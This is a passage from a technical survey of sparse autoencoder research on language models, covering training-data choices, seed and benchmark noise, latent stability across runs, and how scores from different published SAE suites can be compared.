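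For a model whose developers have published nothing about its training data, self-generated text is a reasonable choice that seems to have few drawbacks, but these experiments give no strong reason to prefer it to varied web text. The study didn't include any chat models, for which the case for using the model's own replies is stronger. Kissane and colleagues suggest that such replies might work better than those in the LmSys conversations, which other models wrote.

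### The mix of languages

An SAE trained mostly on English has the same problem with other languages as an SAE trained on web text has with chats. Researchers often don't choose the mix of languages deliberately but take whatever the corpus contains. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) uses public SAEs trained on RedPajama-v2, which consists mainly of English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. If such an SAE has no latent for something in Hindi, the cause may be the corpus rather than the language model.

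*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) describes training text that includes about 500 million tokens of English from Wikipedia, and articles from 128 other Wikipedias in proportion to each one's number of active users. This weighting favours languages with many editors, which do not necessarily have many speakers.

*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) has the cleanest design so far because it varies only the corpus. For each base model, it trains one set of SAEs on 2.1 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and another on 2.1 billion tokens spread evenly over 21 languages, with the same SAE type, width and training settings. Any difference between the two sets should therefore come from the text or from chance.

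A comparison of multilingual and English SAEs can hold constant either the total number of training tokens or the number per language. Here the totals are equal, so the multilingual SAEs are trained on only 100 million tokens of English, a twenty-first of what the English SAEs are trained on. They also have to divide the same number of latents among more languages. If the languages shared no latents, an SAE with 16,384 latents would have about 780 for each language. But an SAE needs only one latent for a concept that the model represents in the same way across languages, so how many more latents are needed when languages are added depends on how much the model shares between them.

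If code, mathematics and other kinds of text differ in how easy they are to reconstruct, changing the mix can shift an SAE's average score without improving its latents.

### Passage length, special tokens and shuffling

Two teams that both report training on the Pile may still have used quite different activations, because an activation depends on the words before it and the passage length limits how much earlier text there is. Gao and colleagues used passages of 64 tokens, while Cho and colleagues used 128 for GPT-2 small, 512 for the Llama models and 1,024 for Gemma. Training data made of 64-token passages cannot contain a feature such as a contradiction of something stated a page earlier.

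How a trainer cuts up documents also matters. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* keeps only the first 256 tokens of each English article and packs these excerpts together to fill Gemma 2 2B's context window. The training data therefore contains many introductions and definitions but little from the middle of articles. Although the context window is long, each stretch of related text is at most 256 tokens.

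The first token of a passage often needs separate treatment. In many language models, its activation is far longer than the others, and squared error gives long vectors much more weight. Suppose the first activation is 30 times as long as the rest, the SAE reconstructs it perfectly, and the EV on all other tokens is 0.75. Treating variance as squared length, which is roughly right here, gives:

| Passage length | Share of the variance from first tokens | Reported EV |
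|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | 93% | 0.98 |
| 1,024 tokens | 47% | 0.87 |
| Any length, first token dropped | 0% | 0.75 |

The SAE is equally good on ordinary tokens in all three rows. Long activations on the first token can also waste training, because early on most of the loss comes from errors on that single, uninformative token. Dividing all activations by one constant, as O'Neill and colleagues do, leaves this imbalance unchanged. Correcting it requires dropping the first token, removing activations above some length, or rescaling each activation separately.

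Researchers can use a length filter without knowing where the unusual activations are, but it can also remove unusual tokens they want to study. Ghosh and colleagues' cutoff, ten times a reference length, is loose enough to make this unlikely. Any rule that selects activations by their geometry changes the training distribution, as farthest-point sampling does on purpose.

Other special tokens are riskier to remove. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* strips the markers at the start and end of a text, which is harmless for encyclopedia articles. But in chats, the markers between turns carry a lot of information. The chat SAE's best refusal latents activate on these tokens, and Smith and colleagues could detect harmful intent about as well from the marker that ends the user's turn as from the whole prompt. Filtering these tokens out of a chat dataset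 would remove the SAE's best training data on refusal.

Shuffling changes which activations appear in the same batch, but usually not which ones the SAE trains on overall. Neighbouring tokens have similar activations, so a batch taken from a few passages is less varied than its size suggests. SAEBench's buffer of 250,000 activations holds about 244 passages of 1,024 tokens. O'Neill and colleagues kept 30,000 passages of that length in memory, more than half of their dataset. A small buffer also can't correct for the order of the documents. If a corpus has all its code at the end, the SAE will train mostly on code while the learning rate is falling.

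Some SAE designs cannot be trained on fully shuffled tokens. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* compares ordinary and Matryoshka SAEs trained on shuffled single tokens, another type trained on pairs of neighbouring tokens, and the persistent SAE, which needs unbroken sequences because it carries information from one token to the next. All of them train on about 500 million tokens, but a difference in their scores could come partly from how the tokens were batched.

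*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) uses the same filter to prepare the training and evaluation text, which prevents an accidental mismatch between them. For each configuration, it also includes two runs that differ only in the order of the data, to show how much the order affects the results.

### Specialised or broad text?

An SAE with a fixed number of latents will learn more relevant latents for a particular subject if it is trained on text about that subject. The refusal experiment is the best evidence, because both SAEs had the same width, budget and formatting, and the test used a direction that did not come from either SAE. The medical results agree but have weaker controls.

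The same experiment shows why an SAE should also be tested on text unlike its training data. Each SAE had an EV of about 81% on its own kind of text, so the difference between them appeared only when each was scored on the other's text and in the refusal test. A specialised SAE should therefore be reported with scores on its own domain, on general text and on its intended task, along with the L0 for each, because L0 changes with the text.

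Broad text is better for auditing a model for unexpected behaviour, which these scores don't measure, because the researcher can't choose the domain in advance. An SAE trained only on medical exams, for example, would be poor at detecting that a model has started to deceive its users. Narrow text can also cause problems within its own subject. In the discussion below *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, one author guesses that an SAE with many latents and only a few concepts to learn would use the spare latents for niche combinations of those concepts, which is another case of feature splitting.

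For most purposes a mixture is probably better than either extreme. In the calculation for mixed text, giving a rare subject a tenth of the tokens made its features 100 times more common and did very little harm to the others. Consistent with this, Kissane and colleagues cite a result from Anthropic in which adding synthetic text about bioweapons to the usual mix led an SAE to learn more features related to them.

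Smith and colleagues recommend finetuning a good general SAE, if one is already available, as the default for chat models, since it worked about as well as training from scratch and took less effort. They also tried resetting some of the latents before finetuning, to make room for new concepts. This appeared to lower the interpretability scores and made no significant difference in probing, although they call their conclusions a little uncertain. The new latents may have had too little training to replace what the old ones had learned.

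## How much scores and features vary by chance

Many of the comparisons so far use one SAE per setting. Two SAEs trained with the same recipe would also differ somewhat, so we need to know how large such chance differences are before crediting a recipe with a better score. They have three sources:

| What changes | What stays the same | Why the score moves |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluation's random seed | the SAE | many evaluations fit small classifiers or sample latents at random |
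| The training seed | the recipe | the SAE starts from different weights |
| The checkpoint | the training run | the SAE keeps changing as training goes on |

### Running an evaluation again on the same SAE

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured all three for SAEBench, which he helped write. He ran each evaluation five times with different seeds on the same Gemma Scope SAE, which has 65k latents and comes from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, so any spread in the scores is noise from the evaluations.

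The audit includes sae-probes, a version of sparse probing that was added to SAEBench after publication. It uses 113 classification tasks instead of the standard version's five.

| Metric | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, disentanglement score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
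| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents deleted | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last column gives the smallest difference in score between two SAEs, each evaluated once, that evaluation noise is unlikely to explain. For TPP with 50 deleted latents, this difference is almost as large as the score itself.

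The threshold follows from a standard test. If a single evaluation has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between two independent evaluations has a variance of $2\sigma^2$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. With a known $\sigma$, chance would produce a difference above $1.96\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$ only 5% of the time. Here we have only an estimate $s$ from five runs, so a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom replaces the normal distribution and 2.776 replaces 1.96:

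$$|\Delta|^{*} = 2.776 \times \sqrt{2}\; s \approx 3.93\,s.$$

Suppose SAE A scores 0.740 on one-latent sparse probing and SAE B scores 0.720. The gap of 0.020 is below $3.93 \times 0.009 \approx 0.035$, so it could easily be noise. Averaging $S$ evaluations of each SAE lowers the threshold to $t\,s\sqrt{2/S}$, where $t$ has $2S-2$ degrees of freedom. With five evaluations each, this comes to about $1.46\,s$, or 0.013, and the same gap would count as real. (Chanin gives rougher multipliers of 1.6 for three evaluations and 1.0 for five, but his formula yields 2.27 and 1.46.)

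These thresholds don't carry over exactly to other SAEs. Chanin repeated the test on three more public SAEs and says the noise varies by up to about a factor of two, but his tables contain larger differences. For TPP with 50 deleted latents, the standard deviation was 0.025 on a 16k SAE for Gemma 2 2B and 0.003 on one for Llama 3.1 8B. Each threshold also applies to a single comparison, so someone who compares two equally good SAEs on 34 scores should expect one or two differences to exceed the thresholds by chance.

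A difference above the threshold shows that these two SAEs differ, but not that one's recipe is better, because retraining either SAE could change its score.

### Checkpoints and training seeds

Chanin next trained four deliberately different SAEs on Gemma 2 2B: one BatchTopK and one Matryoshka SAE at each of $k = 50$ and $k = 100$. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on 1.5 billion tokens. He ran the benchmark at 28 checkpoints and compared how much scores differed between the four SAEs with how much they fluctuated between checkpoints of the same SAE, after removing the smooth trend of training.

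The spread was 14 times the jitter for MSE, five to seven times for sae-probes, about four times for one-latent sparse probing, and less than twice for automated interpretability. When the ratio is near one, picking the better SAE from a single checkpoint is close to guessing.

Some scores also got worse during training. TPP fell for all four SAEs when the test deleted 50 or more latents, although it rose when the test deleted 10 or fewer. SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs even with 10 deleted latents, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. Chanin concludes that a metric with this behaviour measures something other than quality.

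That doesn't quite follow from the training curves alone. Absorption also gets worse during training, and this seems to be a real change in the SAE. SCR could fall because longer training spreads gender over more latents, in which case the lower score would be accurate.

To measure the effect of the training seed, Chanin trained 12 Matryoshka SAEs on 300 million tokens each. They came in four variants, which differed only in how many nested widths training sampled at each step, and each variant had three seeds. Small changes like this are what researchers usually want a benchmark to judge. He then split the variance of each score into three parts:

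$$\text{variant share} = \frac{V_{\text{variant}}}{V_{\text{variant}} + V_{\text{seed}} + V_{\text{checkpoint}}}.$$

$V_{\text{variant}}$ is the variance between the variants' average scores, $V_{\text{seed}}$ the variance between seeds of one variant, and $V_{\text{checkpoint}}$ the variance within one run. In simulations with pure noise, the variant share exceeded 0.20 less than once in 1,000 trials, so 0.20 was the threshold.

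| Metric | Variant | Seed | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of live latents | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Explained variance | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| RAVEL, disentanglement score | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| TPP, 10 latents deleted | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
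| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.24 |

Only seven of 34 metrics passed: the first four in the table, MSE, the cosine similarity between activation and reconstruction, and sae-probes with five latents. Three of the seven measure reconstruction in nearly the same way, so they amount to fewer than seven distinct measures. The checkpoint part includes real improvement during training, so the variant share is somewhat too low for metrics that were still rising.

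In one-latent sparse probing, the seed affected scores far more than the variant did. Seed differences may explain the erratic sparse probing scores of Ghosh and colleagues, since each score came from a separate training run. Evaluation noise alone would rarely produce swings that large.

On nine of the 34 metrics, the best variant was different for each of the three seeds. If the best variant were random on every metric, this would happen on about 13 of them. The variance shares are better evidence of how much scores vary by chance.

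*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) also found, using five tiny SAEs with 64 latents each, that training seeds matter more than evaluation data. In its main comparison, the standard error from training seeds was 0.0038, about twice the 0.0018 from the choice of evaluation documents. In such a case, training another SAE reduces the uncertainty more than evaluating on more text does.

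### Checking metrics against known features

A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin tested sparse probing, TPP and SCR on SynthSAEBench, which builds artificial activations from 16,384 known feature directions. About two thirds of the features form 128 trees. Within a tree, a child feature is present only if its parent is, and siblings never occur together. Some features are much more common than others, as in real text.

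He trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents, using five SAE types and seven values of L0. To measure their true quality, he matched their decoder directions one-to-one with the real features and averaged the cosine similarities. He then rebuilt the three benchmark tasks with artificial features and checked whether better SAEs scored higher. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the metric ranks the SAEs in order of true quality.

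| Metric | Few latents used or deleted | Many latents used or deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features (1 or 16) | +0.70 | +0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combined features (1 or 16) | +0.48 | +0.87 |
| TPP (10 or 500) | −0.03 | +0.60 |
| SCR (10 or 500) | +0.65 | −0.64 |

TPP's correlation with quality on features too rare for such narrow SAEs to learn should also have been near zero, but it was +0.42 with 10 deleted latents. SCR with 10 deleted latents ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones, despite looking acceptable in the table. SCR's correlation also ranged from −0.10 to +0.90 across three variations of the artificial data, although each test used only five trained SAEs.

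Chanin advises against using SCR or TPP at all. This weakens some of the evidence about width, such as the lower SCR scores of wide SAEs and the advantage of Matryoshka SAEs on SCR. It doesn't overturn these findings, because Karvonen and colleagues' main results used 20 deleted latents, a setting where SCR still correlated positively with true quality.

Some of the better metrics, including sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretability, use only the encoder, so they can't detect faults in the decoder. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a real Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent wrote some other latent's direction. Scores on these three metrics stayed the same to within noise, while RAVEL's disentanglement score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. An SAE with random weights and the same L0 scored 0.745 on sae-probes, compared with 0.881 for the real one, so a score that looks good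 may be only slightly better than a random SAE's.

The audit's training runs use only Gemma 2 2B, and three seeds give only a rough split of the variance. The four larger runs had one seed each. Automated interpretability and RAVEL need real language, so this method can't check them against artificial features. The audit also leaves out absorption and unlearning. One artificial data generator, even with variations, may fail to reproduce whatever makes real features hard to find.

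### A cost that probing missed

A benchmark can also fail to detect a real change because it averages over ordinary text. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, tested how much memory SAE training can save by storing numbers with fewer bits. It is signed only "chanind-goodfire", a handle that resembles Chanin's name. The study compared 11 precision settings on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 3B, with 32,768 latents and 500 million tokens. It reports 72 matched SAEs, although 11 settings on two models with three seeds each would make 66.

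The optimiser stores running averages for every weight and uses them to compute the next update. Storing these averages in 8 bits lowered the sae-probes score for Gemma by 0.0027 AUROC. Full-precision runs with different seeds varied by 0.0056, so this drop is not evidence that 8-bit storage hurts performance. There was no clear drop on RAVEL either.

The results were different on the first token of each passage, which the SAEs hadn't been trained on. In Gemma, the activations of these tokens are about 14 times as long as ordinary ones. On these tokens, the SAEs trained with 8-bit averages had 23.46 times the reconstruction error of the full-precision SAEs. Stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that small updates aren't always lost, reduced this to 2.1 times.

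Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the failure, because the SAEs worked well on another excluded group of tokens, whose activations are shorter than usual. But the extra error would hardly matter to the many trainers who drop the first token from both training and use. The change also showed up in ordinary reconstruction scores. EV was 0.806 with 8-bit averages and 0.815 at full precision, while two runs with identical settings differed by only about 0.0001. However, EV didn't show how badly the change affected rare inputs.

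The same study compared 12 SAEs of different widths and token budgets, all trained with 8-bit averages. Their probing scores stayed between 0.775 and 0.792. Each SAE's error on first tokens was between 8 and more than 5,500 times its error on ordinary tokens, and this ratio tended to rise with both width and training length. The ratio also rose at full precision, from 2.8 to 17 when the width went from 32,768 to 131,072, so low precision isn't the only cause.

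The smallest difference that probing could detect among those 12 SAEs was 0.028 AUROC, several times the thresholds from reseeding a fixed SAE. Two runs with identical settings differed by 0.0084 AUROC. chanind-goodfire attributes most of this difference to fitting the probes, since the two SAEs had almost the same EV and L0. In the audit, refitting probes on a fixed SAE moved accuracy by only 0.001 to 0.002, though accuracy and AUROC aren't directly comparable. Different latents could explain the difference just as well, since SAEs with equal EV can have quite different latents.

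### SAEs that differ only in their seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia-160M. Both SAEs were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only their starting weights differed. Like Ghosh and colleagues, Paulo and Belrose counted shared latents by matching both encoder and decoder directions.

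Only 42% of the latents were shared between seeds, and only 30% for SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. Using nearest-neighbour matching instead gave essentially the same share. With nine seeds for Pythia-160M, about 35% of an SAE's latents still appeared in none of the other eight SAEs.

The share fell as the SAEs got wider or $k$ got larger, and rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs agreed more than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. This helps explain why Leask and colleagues found a higher share, 94%, between SAEs for GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose attribute that figure to fewer latents and the use of ReLU.

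*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports a similar trend with width. SAEs trained with two different seeds shared 92% of their latents at a width of 512, 87% at 4,096 and 55% at 32,768. The widest SAEs also had twice the $k$ of the others, so width may not account for the whole drop.

Unmatched latents can be meaningful. One unmatched latent in Pythia-160M responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations well. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of words. On average, latents that appeared with more seeds were easier to describe, but many latents that appeared in only one run also had good descriptions.

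Public SAEs can give a false impression of agreement. The DeepMind team told Paulo and Belrose that every Gemma Scope SAE started from the same random seed, so latents in two of these SAEs may be similar partly because of the shared seed.

### How often each latent comes back

Two runs can only show whether a latent reappeared once. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, $k = 64$ and a billion tokens. For each latent of one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7:

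$$\hat p_i = \frac{\text{number of other SAEs with a match for latent } i}{95}.$$

They call a latent stable if $\hat p_i$ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. The average $\hat p_i$ was about 0.75, well above Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but this test ignores encoder directions and the SAEs were half as wide.

| SAE type | L0 | EV | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
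| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |

ReLU SAEs were the most stable but reconstructed worst. The runs had different random starting weights, so a dead latent that kept its starting direction would count as unstable. Dead latents therefore can't explain the ReLU SAEs' stability, though they might in comparisons between runs that share starting weights. At an equal EV of 0.902, JumpReLU had about a third as many unstable latents as TopK.

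Raising $k$ made TopK latents less stable, which agrees with Paulo and Belrose. This is also a reason for caution about the higher L0 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue for, although this test only went up to $k = 80$, far below the values they favour.

The effect of width was less consistent. When width increased from 16k to 65k latents, the unstable share fell from 22% to 9% in layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% in layer 7 of Pythia-160M. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the unstable share stayed below 3%, while the stable share fell from 56% to 48%. Wider SAEs therefore tend to be less reproducible, but there are exceptions.

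In the main setting, the stable share kept growing slowly with more training, but the unstable share was still about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

Unstable latents were active less than half as often as stable ones and mostly responded to spelling, such as words that start with "Tor". Stable latents more often responded to phrases, grammatical roles or groups of related words. Deleting unstable latents barely changed EV or the model's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues deleted four times as many of them to make up for their lower frequency.

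### Different latents in the same subspace

An unstable latent may still describe something real. Suppose the model uses all directions in a plane equally, and an SAE covers the plane with three latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Another run might put them at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Both sets span the same plane and can reconstruct any point in it, but the closest latents from the two runs are 60 degrees apart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none of them match.

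Gerasimov and colleagues argue that this happens in GPT-2. They found that the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable latents accounted for another SAE's unstable latents almost as well as the second SAE's own main directions did. A simple classifier that recognised one SAE's unstable latents from their decoder directions worked nearly as well on another SAE. The classifier is the stronger evidence that unstable latents occupy a particular region, because any two SAEs for the same layer would share some overall structure.

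They also built artificial data with 80 ordinary features and 20 features confined to a plane. The SAEs recovered the ordinary features almost perfectly with every seed, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the region they spanned was similar from run to run.

The region in GPT-2 has many more dimensions than a plane. Its effective dimension, which counts directions by how evenly the latents use them, was 59 to 65% of the full 768, compared with about 80% for stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that their artificial example shows one way instability can arise, not that every unstable latent arises that way. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) predicts that the choice of starting weights and regularisation will affect agreement on single directions more than agreement on the subspaces that contain them.

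Training many SAEs can also produce a more stable one. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and trained the result for about 2 million more tokens. It reached almost the same EV as a normal SAE. Its SAEBench scores were mixed:

| Metric | Normal SAE | Pooled SAE | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
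| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.656 | 0.673 | 0.024 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.818 | 0.850 | 0.012 |
| SCR, 20 latents deleted | 0.269 | 0.258 | 0.016 |
| TPP, 20 latents deleted | 0.107 | 0.090 | 0.004 |

The last column applies the $3.93\,s$ rule to Chanin's reseeds of a different GPT-2 SAE, so it is only a guide. By that rule, the gain in probing and the loss in SCR could both be noise. The gain in interpretability and the loss in TPP look real, though TPP may be of limited value as a metric.

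### Tying the encoder to the decoder

Pooling requires many training runs. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, claim to make a single run more reproducible by restricting its weights. Let $w_i$ be the direction that latent $i$ detects and $d_i$ the direction it writes. Their method forces

$$w_i \cdot d_i = 1$$

for every latent throughout training. To do so, it trains a free vector $a_i$ and computes the encoder direction from it:

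$$w_i = a_i + \frac{1 - a_i \cdot d_i}{\lVert d_i\rVert^2}\,d_i.$$

The motivation comes from a case with one latent and no offsets. If the activation is $x = c\,d$, the latent's value is $c\,(w \cdot d)$ and the reconstruction is $c\,(w \cdot d)\,d$, which equals $x$ only if $w \cdot d = 1$. Matched initialisation gives SAEs this property at the start when the decoder columns have length 1, but ordinary training does not enforce it. Brzozowski and Chung found that many latents in ordinary SAEs end up with $w \cdot d$ near zero, and that these tend to be harder to interpret and less likely to have a match in another SAE.

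On Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, the constraint improved reconstruction and nearly eliminated dead latents. Stability was measured by averaging each latent's similarity to its nearest neighbour in an SAE trained with another seed. With 65k latents on Gemma 2 2B, the aligned SAEs were more stable by this measure throughout training.

The stability claim needs a stronger test. The main experiments trained on only 50 million tokens, and TopK latents are still changing quickly at that point. Having fewer dead latents would also raise the average by itself, because dead latents often keep random directions that match nothing. Comparing only live latents would show whether the constraint also makes them more consistent. The study's evidence that the latents are more useful comes from SCR, the metric Chanin advises against.

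### When to call a latent a discovery

A latent can have a clear description and still not reappear with another seed. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Many of the latents still received high interpretability scores, but very few reappeared with other seeds.

A second training run is a useful first check of whether a latent is stable, but it isn't enough to establish that. In the main GPT-2 setting, an average latent had about a 75% chance of reappearing in any other run, and 52% of latents were stable, so only about two thirds of the latents that reappear in one extra run would be stable.

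More runs narrow this down. If a latent reappears in all of $n$ extra runs, we can be 95% confident that its chance of reappearing is at least $0.05^{1/n}$:

| Extra runs, all with a match | Lowest plausible chance of reappearing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |

This assumes the researcher chose the latent before looking at the extra runs. Picking the best-matching latent after seeing those runs would make the result look stronger than it is.

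When a latent from one SAE has no match in other runs, the researcher should make a narrower claim about it. The Supreme Court latent shows that a pattern from one run can be worth studying, but its discoverer could say only that one SAE found a useful direction for it. If several SAEs find different directions that span the same subspace, the subspace is the better candidate for a discovery. Someone who found a possible deception latent in this situation should test whether the subspace affects the model's behaviour before building a theory around one direction in it.

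Greater stability from a method like aligned training helps only if the latents are also correct. A constraint can make SAEs more similar by causing them all to learn the same mistake. Even ordinary training can do this, because the sparsity incentive behind absorption is the same for every seed. A "starts with S" latent that fails to activate on "short" could recur across runs, so a researcher also has to look for S-words that don't activate it.

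## When results from different studies can be compared

Two published SAEs usually differ in more than their random seeds. Their trainers may have used different language models, training text and numbers of tokens, and may have computed scores differently even when the scores share a name. A new evaluation can remove some of these differences, but removing others requires training new SAEs.

### The recipes behind well-known SAEs

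Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope* so that outside researchers could study whole language models without paying to train SAEs. It contains more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions that differ only in sparsity. They cover every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and three layers of the 27B model. In the two smaller models, each layer has separate SAEs for its attention output, its MLP output, and the residual stream, the running vector to which both outputs are added. SAEBench's suite covers only one layer in each of two models but includes seven SAE types.

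The table below also includes three research studies. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) compared a new type of SAE with older ones. The replay study is *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, and the chunk study is *Beyond Token Scale*.

| SAEs | Language model and layer | Type | Width | Tokens | Text | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
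| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, all layers; 27B, three layers | JumpReLU | 16k to 1M | 4 to 16 billion | same mix as Gemma 1's pretraining | several values per SAE |
| SAEBench | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12; Pythia-160M, layer 8 | seven types | 4k to 65k | 500 million | the Pile | targets of 20 to 640 |
| Switch study | GPT-2 small, layer 8 | Switch, TopK, Gated, ReLU | 25k to 197k | 820 million | OpenWebText | 8 to 128 |
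| Replay study, main runs | Llama-3.1 8B, layer 15 | BatchTopK | 16k to 128k | 128 million to 1.28 billion | FineWeb | 32 |
| Chunk study | Qwen3.5 9B, layer 21 | five types | 65k | 1 billion | the Pile | 128 |

OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4 is far larger than any of these. It has 16 million TopK latents and was trained on 40 billion tokens. Outside researchers can't test it against other SAEs because GPT-4's activations are private. *Llama Scope* is closer to Gemma Scope in coverage, with 256 SAEs across every layer and sublayer of the base version of Llama-3.1 8B. Each has 32k or 128k latents and uses a modified form of TopK.

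Teams that trained SAEs on the same layer of the same language model still used different recipes. Gemma Scope and SAEBench both cover layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, but they used different text and different numbers of tokens. Llama Scope and the replay study both cover layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B, but Llama Scope uses its modified TopK and the replay study mainly uses BatchTopK. The recipe can also vary within a suite. For Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind used 4 billion tokens for SAEs with 16k latents, 16 billion for those with 1 million, and 8 billion for all widths in between. Its SAEs also read the stored activations at different speeds, so they did not necessarily see the same data in the same order, whereas all SAEs in SAEBench did.

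### One SAE, two scores

Reconstruction errors expressed as percentages can have different denominators. EV divides the error by the variance, but Google DeepMind and Karvonen and colleagues both rescale activations during training to have an average squared length of 1. An error from their training logs is therefore a fraction of the average squared length, which includes the mean activation as well as the variance around it.

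Suppose the squared length of the mean activation is 0.6. The variance is then 0.4, and an SAE with an error of 0.1 gets two different scores:

$$1 - \frac{0.1}{1} = 0.90, \qquad 1 - \frac{0.1}{0.4} = 0.75.$$

A reader could easily take both numbers for "variance explained", but only 0.75 is the EV. Converting between them is easy but requires the variance, which the paper may not give.

Loss recovered has a similar problem, because it depends on how much the language model's loss rises when the evaluator sets the activations to zero. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, published these figures for Gemma 7B, an older Google model. Its ordinary loss on their text was 2.54. The table shows the score of an SAE that raises this loss by 0.10, at different places in the model.

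| Where the SAE sits | Model's loss with activations set to zero | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, layer 13 | 30.36 | 99.6% |
| Residual stream, layer 20 | 19.59 | 99.4% |
| Residual stream, layer 27 | 12.45 | 99.0% |
| MLP output, layer 27 | 26.11 | 99.6% |
| MLP output, layer 20 | 2.69 | 31% |
| Attention output, layer 20 | 2.57 | −233% |

All six SAEs harm the model equally. The last score is negative because the model does better with no attention output from that layer than with the SAE's reconstruction of it.

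An SAE on the layer 13 residual stream could raise the model's loss by 0.56, more than a fifth of its original value, and still score 98% on loss recovered.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest reporting the raw increase in loss instead. They note that both measures rank SAEs in the same order within one layer and component, because each is then a linear function of the other. The choice matters when comparing different parts of a model, since the best place to put an SAE seems to depend on the measure. In their experiments, residual-stream SAEs tended to recover much more of the loss than MLP or attention SAEs. In Gemma Scope, residual-stream SAEs caused the largest increases in loss, while the share of unexplained variance was roughly the same for all three.

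### Differences in the test text

Google DeepMind tested its SAEs on 1,024-token passages from the same mix of text it had trained them on, while SAEBench uses 128-token passages from OpenWebText. In Gemma Scope's residual-stream SAEs, error rises steeply over the first few tokens of a passage and then more slowly. Seven eighths of the tokens in a 1,024-token passage come after position 128, so the same SAE should have a higher average error on the longer passages.

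No single correction works for every SAE, because the error changes with token position in different ways. For attention outputs, the error is almost flat after 100 tokens. For MLP outputs, it peaks around the tenth token and then declines slightly. Passage length can also vary within a study. Ghosh and colleagues used passages of 2,048 tokens for Qwen3-8B and 1,024 for their other two models, so the conditions differed slightly between models.

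The subject of the text also matters. Google DeepMind ran its SAEs on separate parts of the Pile and found the smallest increase in loss on mathematics problems and the largest on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings. The researchers suspect that mathematics is easy because it is formulaic, and that Europarl is hard because the training text was mostly English.

Special tokens, such as the marker at the start of a text, can also distort an average. Google DeepMind left these tokens out of both training and testing. SAEBench masks them for every SAE because some suites of SAEs were not trained on them. Its scores therefore don't reflect how well the other SAEs reconstruct these tokens, but this is a reasonable trade-off for testing every SAE the same way.

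Numerical precision seems to matter less when testing SAEs. Google DeepMind trained its SAEs with 32-bit numbers and found a negligible difference in reconstruction when it ran them with 16-bit ones.

### Scores from different language models

Even the same test can mean different things for two language models. Karvonen and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 16k latents on Pythia-1B and on an untrained copy with random weights. The SAEs for the untrained copy scored higher on targeted probe perturbation (TPP).

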